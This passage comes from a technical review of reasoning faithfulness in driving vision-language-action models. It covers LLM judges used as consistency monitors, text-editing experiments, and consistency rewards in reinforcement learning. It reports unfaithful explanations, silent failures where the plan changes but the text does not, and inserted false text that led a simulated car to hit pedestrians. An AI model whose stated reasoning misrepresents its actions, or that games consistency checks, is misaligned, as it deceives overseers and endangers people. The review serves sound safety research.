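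Some developers build the distinction into their labels. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) uses one set of labels for going straight or turning and another for keeping or changing lanes, so a car on a left turn can also be keeping its lane. Each label applies to an interval within the 6.4 seconds, which helps with manoeuvres that happen in stages. The training data for *XCoT-VLA* (2026) likewise use displacement relative to the lane as evidence of what the car did. *WorkDrive* (2026), which covers driving through roadworks, instead derives the direction from the average curvature of the trajectory, so the result again combines the driver's choice with the shape of the road.

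### Better evidence or a better judge

For the November revision, Yu and colleagues tested four judges with each kind of evidence. Qwen3.5-4B is a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card, and Opus 5.5 is one of Anthropic's frontier models. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | F1, raw waypoints | F1, lane-aware | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
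|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 22 → 23 | 28 → 16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 19 → 21 | 16 → 7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 18 → 21 | 15 → 4 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 21 → 23 | 28 → 22 |

With raw waypoints, the four judges score almost the same, and the frontier model gains very little from its greater ability. This makes sense if the waypoints don't contain enough information to identify the manoeuvre. A path that swerves right on a straight road can have the same coordinates as one that nudges left on a right-hand bend. Even a judge that reasons well can't tell the two apart from the coordinates, so it can only guess from the wording of the explanation.

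The small judge with lane data therefore did better than Opus 5.5 without it, with an F1 of 0.71 against 0.61. It caught 23 of the 26 mismatches, while Opus 5.5 caught 18, and it raised nearly the same number of false alarms (16 against 15). It also had the higher F1 at each of the four possible cut-offs between consistent and inconsistent. With only 26 mismatches, though, a handful of different verdicts would change the size of the gap.

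The lane data may not account for all of the improvement. Yu and colleagues point out that they also adapted the scoring rubric and the prompt's worked examples to the new evidence, and that the gains reflect all of these changes. Their August results suggest that the instructions could matter a great deal to a small judge. In that version, lane data raised the F1 of GPT-5.5 from 0.59 to 0.75, but the F1 of Qwen3.5-4B fell from 0.56 to 0.54. The small model caught all 26 mismatches by flagging 70 of the 100 pairs, and its false alarms rose from 33 to 44. It had the information it needed but apparently couldn't use it to recognise the pairs that matched.

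Judges outside driving can also wrongly flag more claims when they receive more material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports on judges that look for unsupported sentences in text about an article. When the judge received a reference answer as well as the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. It treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, even if the article supported it. A judge with only the reference scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 scored by a judge with no evidence. So evidence helps if it covers the claim being checked, but it can make the judge less accurate if the judge treats it as a complete account.

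It is also unclear which judges benefit most. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that smaller models gained more from a reference answer when they compared the quality of responses. The driving results show the opposite pattern, with Opus 5.5 improving most. This may be because a good reference answer gives the judge part of the solution, whereas the judge still has to interpret a table of lane offsets.

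### False alarms and delay

A monitor in a moving car would have to respond to each alarm it raised, for example by making the car plan again or handing control to a simpler system. False alarms would interrupt normal driving, and engineers would have to decide how many to accept.

The monitor's results depend heavily on the cut-off on the judge's scale. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 flags pairs rated 1 or 2, and catches 21 of the 26 mismatches with 4 false alarms. If it also flagged pairs rated 3, it would catch 25 mismatches, but the false alarms would rise to 17. If it flagged only pairs rated 1, it would miss 19 mismatches. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures on the same 100 pairs as the main results, so the figures show how sensitive the monitor is to the cut-off, but not which setting would work best on new scenes.

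A monitor can also reduce false alarms by requiring two flags in a row, since the model produces a new explanation and a new trajectory every tenth of a second. Yu and colleagues tried this with the small judge on 92 pairs for which they had the preceding steps. False alarms fell from 16 to 2, but the monitor caught only 15 of the 25 mismatches, down from 22. With three flags required, the monitor missed four more mismatches and raised just as many false alarms as with two. Majority votes over three or five steps did worse than a single verdict on both precision and recall.

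Confirmation takes only a tenth of a second, but the larger judges take much longer to reach a verdict. In the August tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5, which ran on remote servers, took from several seconds to tens of seconds for each pair. A trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, so the car could have finished the manoeuvre before the alarm came. Qwen3.5-4B took less than a second on one data-centre graphics card, which is still slow for a model that replans ten times a second. It is fast enough to consider, but it is also one of the two judges that raise the most false alarms. Yu and colleagues suggest training small judges to imitate large ones. For now, the accurate versions are better suited to reviewing recorded drives, where a delay of 20 seconds does no harm.

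### Mismatches and unsafe trajectories

Yu and colleagues also had annotators judge, without considering the explanation, whether each trajectory would create a hazard or break a traffic rule. Nine of the 100 would. They came from 7 of the 26 inconsistent pairs (27%) and 2 of the 74 consistent pairs (2.7%).

A mismatch was therefore a warning sign, and lane data helped the monitors find the dangerous ones. In the August tests, every run of the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, while runs that gave the larger judges raw waypoints found between four and six. But the association between mismatch and danger rests on nine trajectories and doesn't establish that the mismatch caused the danger. A confusing junction might lead a model both to plan a bad path and to write something that path doesn't follow.

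In 19 of the 26 mismatches, the trajectory was safe, so an alarm about consistency is a poor warning of danger. When GPT-5.5 judged the pairs with lane data in August, it raised 27 alarms. Only nine trajectories in the set were unsafe, so at least 18 of those alarms concerned safe ones. The car might have planned a sensible path that the text described badly, and forcing it to follow the text could lead to a worse path.

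Consistency does not guarantee safety either. Two unsafe trajectories matched their explanations, and this number probably understates the problem because the annotators had already removed every explanation that called for an unsafe action. One removed explanation was an instruction to nudge left and overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. A trajectory that followed it would have been consistent but dangerous, and the pair would not have been included in the count of 74.

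The filtering also makes the monitors look more useful than they would be in a car. They were scored only on explanations that humans had approved after studying the scene. On the road, a monitor would also receive the third that the humans rejected, so an alarm could mean that the trajectory, the explanation, or both were wrong. A working system would need to check the explanation against the scene separately for the comparison with the trajectory to be reliable.

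### Claims about other vehicles

Lane data can't be used to check a claim about another vehicle. In one pair, the explanation was "keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is moving slowly ahead", and the annotators judged the trajectory consistent with it. The judge with raw waypoints and the judge with lane data both gave the pair 2 out of 5. Both took the car's slight acceleration to mean that it was closing the gap.

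Whether a car closes the gap to the vehicle ahead also depends on that vehicle's speed. Suppose a car speeds up steadily from 10 to 11 metres per second over six seconds, while the vehicle ahead travels at a constant 12. The car covers 63 metres and the other vehicle 72, so the gap grows by 9 metres even though the car is accelerating. If the vehicle ahead were travelling at 8 metres per second, it would cover 48 metres and the gap would shrink by 15, even though the car's own trajectory would be the same.

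To check an explanation that uses "yield", "merge behind" or "wait for a gap", a monitor needs the positions of the relevant vehicles over time and a way to identify which vehicle the explanation refers to. In a simulator, the position data and the map are exact. A real car would have to track the other vehicles with its own sensors. If the sensors missed the vehicle in front, the monitor might lack the same information as the model that wrote the explanation.

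### Restricting what the model can state

The alternative is to limit the model to statements that a trajectory can confirm. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) describes a driving model that can state only four decisions: stop, slow, keep speed and accelerate. The model gives a target stopping distance with "stop" and a target final speed with the others. A fixed rule assigns one of these decisions to any three-second trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 metres per second means "stop". Otherwise, a drop in speed of more than 1 metre per second means "slow", a rise of more than 1 metre per second means "accelerate", and anything else means "keep speed".

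The comparison needs no judge and leaves no room for interpretation. In simulated driving on ten routes, the stated decision differed from the planned trajectory in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, an earlier model that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline. In one simulated scene, MindDrive's text gave the speed as slow or moderate in five successive frames while its planned speed rose, and the car hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of them.

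The baseline figure depends on how finely the categories divide the actions. Zhang and colleagues had to translate MindDrive's phrases into their four speed decisions, and a phrase such as "moderate speed" doesn't clearly belong to any of them. When they considered only whether the car would yield, by slowing or stopping, MindDrive's mismatch fell to 19.8%. Using only four speed decisions also limits what can be explained, because they can't express a lane change or the reason for braking.

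Although the stated decisions matched the plan almost perfectly, Zhang and colleagues found that they did not match the car's actual motion in 52.4% of frames. They attribute the difference to replanning: the car starts to follow one plan and soon replaces it with another, so three seconds of driving consist of the beginnings of several plans. Some of these mismatches are reasonable. If a model decides to keep its speed and a traffic light changes a second later, the car should brake, and the recorded motion won't match a decision that was correct at the time.

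A good score for agreement between stated decisions and plans doesn't imply a good score for agreement with the motion carried out, or vice versa. SimLingo, another driving model, had a 49.3% mismatch between its stated decisions and its plans, compared with 1.8% for Commit2Drive. But its mismatch with the motion carried out was 21.0%, less than half of Commit2Drive's. The consistency labels in DriveAlignBench also concern planned trajectories, so passing every monitor shows only that the text agreed with the plan at that moment.

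## Does the action depend on the stated reasoning?

A driving model's text and trajectory can agree because the text influenced the trajectory or because both depend on the same camera images. Suppose the images show a red light, and the model writes "stop for the red light" and plans a stop. If the red light alone caused the stop, the model would have planned it even if someone had replaced the sentence with a remark about the weather.

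Training makes agreement between a model's stated reasoning and its actions likely. Each training example in *Alpamayo-R1* pairs a recorded trajectory with a matching driving decision and its causes. A model can learn from these examples to produce matching text and trajectories without using the text to plan.

Text can predict a trajectory without influencing it. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the text that Alpamayo had produced for 1,181 clips and had it predict whether each planned trajectory came to a stop. It was right for 84.3% of the clips, while always predicting "no stop" would have been right for 75.5%. When it predicted a stop, the trajectory stopped 63.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% when it didn't. The text therefore carries some information about the plan but doesn't fully determine it. For 36.9% of the clips,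 another clip had the same text but the opposite outcome. The most common sentence, about keeping distance to the lead vehicle, accompanied 245 plans that covered between 10 and 208 metres.

### Why mutual information doesn't settle the question

As explained earlier, the condition that Mayumu and colleagues set for perfect faithfulness, I(R; T | X) ≈ 0, counts against a model that correctly announces which of two plans it will follow. Suppose that such a model stops behind a parked van half the time and passes it half the time, always writing "stop" or "pass" accordingly. For a single scene, the mutual information between text and trajectory is

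I = Σ p(r, t) × log₂ [ p(r, t) / (p(r) × p(t)) ],

where p(r, t) is the probability that text r and trajectory t occur together. Only two combinations occur here, each with probability 1/2, so

I = 2 × 1/2 × log₂ [ (1/2) / (1/4) ] = 1 bit.

Another model chooses its text with one coin flip and its trajectory with another. All four combinations have probability 1/4, so each logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the total is 0. This model meets the condition, and so does one that always writes "stop" and always drives past the van, because neither of its outputs varies.

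A score of 1 bit doesn't prove faithfulness. A model that writes "stop" only when it passes the van, and "pass" only when it stops, would get the same score. Even when the text is accurate, the random seed might determine both the words and the trajectory, so replacing "stop" with "pass" wouldn't change the trajectory. In a different model, the same replacement might make the car pass the van, even though recordings of the two models could look identical.

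To tell whether the action depends on the stated reasoning, researchers have to compare P(T | do(R = stop), X) with P(T | do(R = pass), X). The "do" means that they set the reasoning text R themselves instead of letting the model produce it. If the text has an effect, the two distributions of trajectories T will differ.

### Editing the model's text

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on four driving VLAs for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset with written descriptions of each scene, and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. In each scene, they took the reasoning that the model had produced, changed it, and had the model plan again from the same images and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

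- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap: insert a decision from another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: use a fixed template to reverse the decision, for example by replacing a stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path is clear.

A trajectory might shift just because the wording has changed. Manalu and colleagues therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. If d is the ADE between the original trajectory and the new one, the paired effect of an edit is

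Δ = d(edit) − d(paraphrase).

Suppose that negating "stop for the pedestrian" moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres on average, while rewording it as "halt for the person ahead" moves it by 0.3 metres. The paired effect is the difference, 0.6 metres. To judge the size of such effects, Manalu and colleagues divided them by the distance the trajectory moved when they blanked the model's cameras. For Alpamayo 1.5 that distance was 3.28 metres, so an effect of 0.6 metres would be 18% of the camera response.

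The percentages below follow from the published ADE figures.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

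Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of content, and even its largest response was 19.46% of the camera response. Alpamayo-R1 responded to rewritten decisions but very little to swapped or negated ones. This is odd if the model was following the decision, since all three edits change the decision. The rewrites may also have changed other details. In the paper's example, the rewrite reverses the nudge and also moves the stopped truck to the other side of the road.

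On average, AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text (15.65%) than to changed content (3.26%). AutoVLA counts twice in these averages because it was tested on both datasets, but the pattern holds for each model, at about 20% against 4% for AutoVLA and about 8% against 1.5% for ORION. This result doesn't show that either model uses the meaning of its text, because an empty explanation, or one made of dots, may simply be an unfamiliar input that disrupts planning.

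Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text changed its trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but putting a false decision in the text changed the trajectory much more. The model may not need the text to plan its usual path, even though the wrong text can change that path. For example, a car that would still stop if its stated reason were deleted might keep moving if it were given a different reason.

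### How large is 19%?

Blanking a car's cameras is an extreme comparison, so a response a fifth as large can still matter. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory by 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which could be enough to leave the car standing in a crosswalk. A small response isn't necessarily a fault, because the images still show the real scene, and a model that ignores a false sentence about it is arguably driving well.

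The subtraction can also hide an effect, because ADE measures distance without direction. If the paraphrase moves every point of the trajectory 0.4 metres to the left and the edit moves them all 0.4 metres forward, the paired effect is zero, even though the two texts led to different paths. Manalu and colleagues don't report the size of the paraphrase effect by itself, so it is hard to know how much this matters. They don't report confidence intervals either, and some of the smallest effects in the table may be indistinguishable from zero.

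A large paired effect doesn't establish that the car did what the edited reasoning called for. If the word "stop" made the model speed the car up, the trajectory would still change, and the edit would count as having an effect.

### Does the car follow the words?

For VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues measured whether replacing a model's text made its planned trajectory longer or shorter. They ran the tests on empty roads in CARLA, a driving simulator. To check the procedure, they also removed each model's own text and put it back unchanged. Alpamayo's trajectories stayed exactly the same, and ORION's moved by less than 2 millimetres.

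Alpamayo 1.5 generally followed the inserted text. On the urban route, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These differences are small for a single plan, but they add up as the car replans. After 5.9 seconds of driving with the sentence about the stationary car, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0). The acceleration text had no clear effect over the same period.

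On a suburban route, the model's own text sometimes mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text with the instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

ORION also reacted to its text, but not to the meaning. A statement that a pedestrian was blocking the lane made it plan to travel 0.19 metres further over three seconds. In simulated driving, the same statement raised its mean speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. One of ORION's own explanations recommended keeping speed but made it brake, shortening the planned distance by 0.43 metres. The same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.42 metres. Replacing each of the explanation's three parts with 150 repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened it by 3.7 metres.

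Yet ORION had the best overall agreement between stated intention and action. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, its action matched its text 96.5% of the time when the text called for acceleration. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text and the action were responding separately to the same images, as in the example of the red light. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have ranked ORION above Alpamayo 1.5, even though Alpamayo 1.5's text influenced its driving far more.

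Manalu and colleagues' editing experiments, which used real footage, support the same ranking. In both studies, ORION is largely insensitive to the meaning of the text, and Alpamayo 1.5 responds more consistently to content than Alpamayo-R1 does. In the simulator, the inserted texts moved Alpamayo-R1's plans by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. NVIDIA gave Alpamayo 1.5 extra training meant to bring its text and actions closer together, which may explain the difference between the two versions.

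The size of the effects is harder to compare. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, which looks different from the simulator's images. A model that interprets images poorly may rely more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their Alpamayo figures as upper bounds. ORION's training data came from CARLA, so its results don't have this problem.

### When the images contradict the text

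Nguyen and colleagues also placed an obstacle in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and inserted a statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the statement, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stationary car filling the lane, the statement had no effect.

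With four trials per condition, the difference between the two pedestrian positions could be chance, but the contrast with the stationary car is clear. How much the action depends on the text varies with the scene, so a single percentage for a model can be misleading. A model tested on streets full of large, obvious obstacles could show almost no dependence on the text, even if a false sentence in that text would cause it to steer into a pedestrian.

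An engineer can learn something from the text about why the car acted only if the text influences the car's actions, but that influence also means a mistake in the text can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues suggest looking for designs that limit how far the text can influence safety-critical actions.

### A test that found no effect

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They took a real scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and inserted five different explanations. One mentioned a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, another mentioned a red signal that required immediate braking, and the others called for accelerating, turning left or turning right. The five explanations produced no measurable difference in the trajectory, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the record of the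 car's past movement. They conclude that the part of the model that produces the trajectory never uses the text.

This result comes from one scene, and the comparison is visual, without measured distances. With the cameras on, the result could be consistent with the other studies, because a green light and an open junction are strong evidence against a sentence about braking. But the text should have been most likely to influence the trajectory when the images and past movement were hidden. OpenREAD, another driving VLA in the same test, did start to follow the inserted text once its images were hidden.

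One possible explanation is that the new text never reached the part of Alpamayo that plans the trajectory. That part uses internal values that the model computes and stores as it generates each word, so new words can't affect the trajectory if an experiment leaves the old values in place. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed these values after every replacement and checked the results. Putting back the model's own text wouldn't reveal a failure to update them, because the trajectory would stay the same either way, so researchers also need at least one edit that they know will change the trajectory.

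Another result from the benchmark suggests that words do affect Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory. Chembu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 questions that changed a fact about the scene, for example by supposing that a green light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory stayed essentially the same for 34.0% of them, compared with 98.7% for ORION. However, a question enters the model at a different point from the model's own reasoning, and random variation may account for some of the changes in trajectory. Still, the other two studies found effects across many scenes and repeated runs, which is stronger evidence than the absence of an effect in one scene.

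### Directional follow-through

Manalu and colleagues used unedited text in the test of left and right moves described earlier. Their directional follow-through rate is the share of trajectories that end on the announced side. The full results also include Alpamayo-R1 and a second dataset for AutoVLA.

| Model and dataset | Ended on the announced side | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
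|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one from the content edits. AutoVLA's trajectory usually matches the stated direction but hardly changes when someone edits the decision. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input. An instruction to turn left could lead the model both to write "left" and to plan a left turn, so the two would again agree because they share a cause.

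The researchers don't say whether they measured direction from the car's initial heading. If they did, bends in the road could account for part of Alpamayo 1.5's low rate. The median endpoints suggest that bends are not the whole explanation. If the car always nudged one metre in the announced direction, and bends to either side were equally common in both groups, the bends would scatter the endpoints, but the medians should still be about two metres apart, not 0.01. With only 155 scenes and widely scattered endpoints, the medians could be some way off, so they don't rule out that explanation. The car might also nudge around a truck and return to the middle of its lane before the 6.4 seconds are over, in which case the last point would not show the manoeuvre. Measuring the largest offset from the lane centre along the whole trajectory would detect it.

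### Removing an object from the images

Researchers can also change the images and have the model generate new text and a new trajectory. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object cited in a model's stated reason for acting, such as a stopped truck, along with its shadows and reflections. They removed 157 objects cited in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's.

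None of the new explanations implied that the missing object was still there, which is good evidence of grounding. But the trajectories didn't always follow the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 originally generated an explanation that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed almost the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of this problem but don't report how often it occurs.

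This kind of experiment can't establish that the trajectory depends on the text, because the edited image can affect both directly. If both change after the truck disappears, the text may still have had no effect on the trajectory. The scene with the reversed nudge is more informative because it shows that a new stated direction was not enough to change the trajectory.

### Silent failures

Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it, then compared Alpamayo-R1's text and trajectory with those from the undamaged images. They sorted 265 runs into four classes:

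| | Trajectory changed | Trajectory unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 221 (83.4%), "faithful" | 5 (1.9%), "reason-only shift" |
| Text unchanged | 38 (14.3%), "silent failure" | 1 (0.4%), "robust" |

They consider silent failures the most dangerous class because someone who reads only the text couldn't tell that the car's plan had changed.

The label "faithful" is too generous. It covers any run in which both outputs changed, whether or not the new text described the new trajectory. The numbers also give no sign that the two changes were connected. The text changed in 226 of the 265 runs and the trajectory in 259. If the changes were completely independent, we would expect both to occur in

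226 × 259 / 265 ≈ 221 runs,

which is exactly what happened. Because only six trajectories stayed the same, the table could hardly have revealed a connection, but the 83.4% isn't evidence of one.

Mayumu and colleagues also don't report how often the text and trajectory would change between two runs on undamaged images, so we can't tell how many of the 259 changed trajectories were due to the blur. Changing only the seed had already produced different explanations for 88% of the clips. They also don't say how far a trajectory had to move to count as changed. In some of the 38 silent failures, the car might have braked only slightly earlier behind the same lead vehicle, in which case the old explanation would still be correct.

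### Changed text as a warning sign

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran a larger test of the same model with the seed fixed. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images from 1,996 scenes, which gave 15,968 comparisons with clean images. The trajectory deviated by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed, 5.3 times as far as the 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same.

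These figures are not the typical distance between two planned positions. According to the paper's formula, the deviation is the square root of the summed squared gaps at all 64 points of the trajectory. If the gap is the same at every point, 21.8 metres works out as

21.8 / √64 ≈ 2.7 metres,

and 4.1 metres as about 0.5. The ratio is unaffected, but the paper's threshold for an unsafe deviation, 5 metres, is less alarming than it sounds. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe it as enough to take a car across several lanes at highway speed, yet a steady gap of just over 0.6 metres would exceed it.

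The researchers changed the images, not the text, and they describe the link as correlational. Heavy fog could hide the car in front from the model, which could change both the explanation and the trajectory. Differences in severity don't account for the whole link, because it also appears within each kind of damage, with a ratio of 12.8 for the lightest noise and 2.7 for the heaviest. But some scenes may be so finely balanced that any disturbance changes both outputs.

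The random numbers might also link the text to the trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the seed before each run, but the model uses random numbers first to choose words and then to generate the trajectory. If a damaged image leads to a longer sentence, the model may start the trajectory from different random numbers. Unless the researchers reset the seed again before generating the trajectory, changed text would tend to come with a different trajectory even if the text had no influence on it.

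They did change the text in one other test, by limiting the model to a single token of reasoning. Its average error against the recorded trajectory was 2.33 metres, compared with 2.06 metres when it wrote a full explanation. Reasoning therefore seems to help Alpamayo-R1 plan, which fits its response to deleted text in the experiments by Manalu and colleagues, but the test doesn't show that the meaning of the text causes the improvement.

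A changed explanation can be a useful warning even if it didn't cause the deviation. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated every change of text as an alarm, 83% of the alarms were correct, and the alarms caught 65% of the deviations above the threshold. This share was 79% with the lightest noise and 63% with the heaviest. A real car would have no clean image for comparison, so the alarm would have to rely on something else, such as sudden changes in the text from one moment to the next.

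The published rates also imply that in about 15% of all comparisons, the trajectory moved beyond the threshold while the text stayed identical. This is close to the 14.3% that Mayumu and colleagues found, but the two studies used different thresholds and image damage, so the match may be a coincidence. The larger study is better evidence that the trajectory can change while the text doesn't, because its fixed seed rules out ordinary variation between runs. Feng and colleagues show that deliberately altered images can lead Alpamayo to plan a collision while its explanation stays the same word for word.

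## What happens when agreement is rewarded in training?

A developer who can score how well a model's stated reasoning matches its actions can also train the model to score higher. *Alpamayo-R1* describes how NVIDIA did this with reinforcement learning, which gives each output a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those with high rewards.

NVIDIA's software converts the planned trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and searches the reasoning text for the intended action. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the software can't find a recognisable decision in the text.

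The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same scene. If r̄ is the group's mean reward, the advantage of output i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road and the model produces four outputs:

| Text | Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Stops | 1 | +0.5 |
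| "Stop" | Drives on | 0 | −0.5 |
| "Keep speed" | Drives on | 1 | +0.5 |
| "Keep speed" | Stops | 0 | −0.5 |

The third output would hit the pedestrian, but it gets the same consistency reward as the first. NVIDIA therefore combines this reward with two others. One is a language model's rating of the text, from 0 to 5, against a reference explanation. The other penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

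The consistency reward also leaves open whether the model removes a mismatch by changing the text or the trajectory.

### Which Alpamayo models had this training

In the paper, reinforcement learning improved reasoning-action consistency by 37%. According to NVIDIA's code guide, the model released in December 2025 lacks that training, so the gain doesn't apply to it. NVIDIA's model card doesn't mention reinforcement learning, which may cause confusion.

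NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 with reinforcement learning. *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (NVIDIA, 2026) credits this training with particular improvements in areas including "alignment", but doesn't specify which rewards the company used.

The low consistency that Mayumu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-R1 is therefore not evidence that the reward failed. *Drive the Thoughts* is more relevant because it found 26 mismatches in 100 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5, so whatever rewards NVIDIA used did not eliminate mismatches.

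### Better driving without better reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves a model's performance, whether or not it is faithful. Alpamayo-R1's reasoning appears to be functional, since the model's trajectory error rose when Priyadershi and Frtunikj limited the reasoning to a single token.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5 on 200 scenes with the same model before reinforcement learning, to see whether driving and reasoning improve together. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the image. The researchers then checked which version had the smaller trajectory error, sideways and along the road.

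The newer version most reliably had a smaller sideways error when its explanation was better than the old one. But its error was also often smaller when its explanation was equally good or worse. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and trajectory improvement weak and inconclusive.

So a developer can't infer better reasoning from better driving. But the comparison doesn't show that the trajectory is independent of the text. Training might have made the steering more precise, which would reduce the error without giving the model anything new to explain.

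### A critic that checks each step

Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner of their own to reason more consistently. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision from a fixed list, followed by 24 waypoints covering six seconds. They define five checks:

1. The description fits the image.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The decision follows from the justification.
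4. The waypoints carry out the decision.
5. The waypoints carry out the justification.

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Foutter and colleagues argue that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the planner could still compute the waypoints directly from the images.

Consistency is necessary for faithfulness only if the model also perceives the scene correctly. If the model mistakes a postbox for a person, its explanation can be faithful and still fail the first check.

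To apply the checks during training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio from a small open-weight model. They gave it 40,000 examples, some with deliberately mismatched parts, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Measured against Gemini's labels, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases) was 87%.

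For the second check, though, Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. The labels therefore don't measure whether the justification follows from the description.

The planner's reward adds the critic's score to the negative trajectory error, along with a term for correct formatting:

r = −ADE + Σ log Pₑ + r(format),

where Pₑ is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to check e being consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is −0.53. If one of them falls to 0.05, the sum is −3.42. One failed check therefore costs the planner as much as an extra 2.9 metres of ADE.

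### Comparing the rewards

Foutter and colleagues trained the same starting model with five different rewards, using about 100,000 scenes from the United States. They tested the resulting models on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and used Gemini to judge consistency.

| Reward | ADE | Passed all five checks | Waypoints matched decision | Waypoints matched justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
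| Trajectory error only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Using Pinocchio as the reward produced the most consistent planner, but its trajectory error was about 4% higher than that of a planner trained on trajectory error alone. It was only 3.9 percentage points more consistent than a planner rewarded for matching reference reasoning, and 2.4 points more on a separate set of American scenes. The planner rewarded for matching reference reasoning also did better on the two checks that involve the image.

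Training on trajectory error alone raised consistency by nearly 16 points, even though that reward doesn't depend on the text. The starting model had already learned to write explanations that fit the human driver's actions, so as its trajectories moved closer to the human's, they would have fit those explanations better too. This agreement has a common cause, the human driver's behavior, and can occur even if the model's actions don't depend on its text.

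ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap are self-consistency rewards, which use the planner's own probabilities instead of a critic. ADE-Reason rewards text that makes the planner's chosen trajectory more probable than it would be with no text:

r = tanh(10 × [log p(trajectory | images, text) − log p(trajectory | images)]).

ADE-Swap compares the planner's own text with text that calls for a different manoeuvre. Neither reward considers whether the text describes the trajectory correctly.

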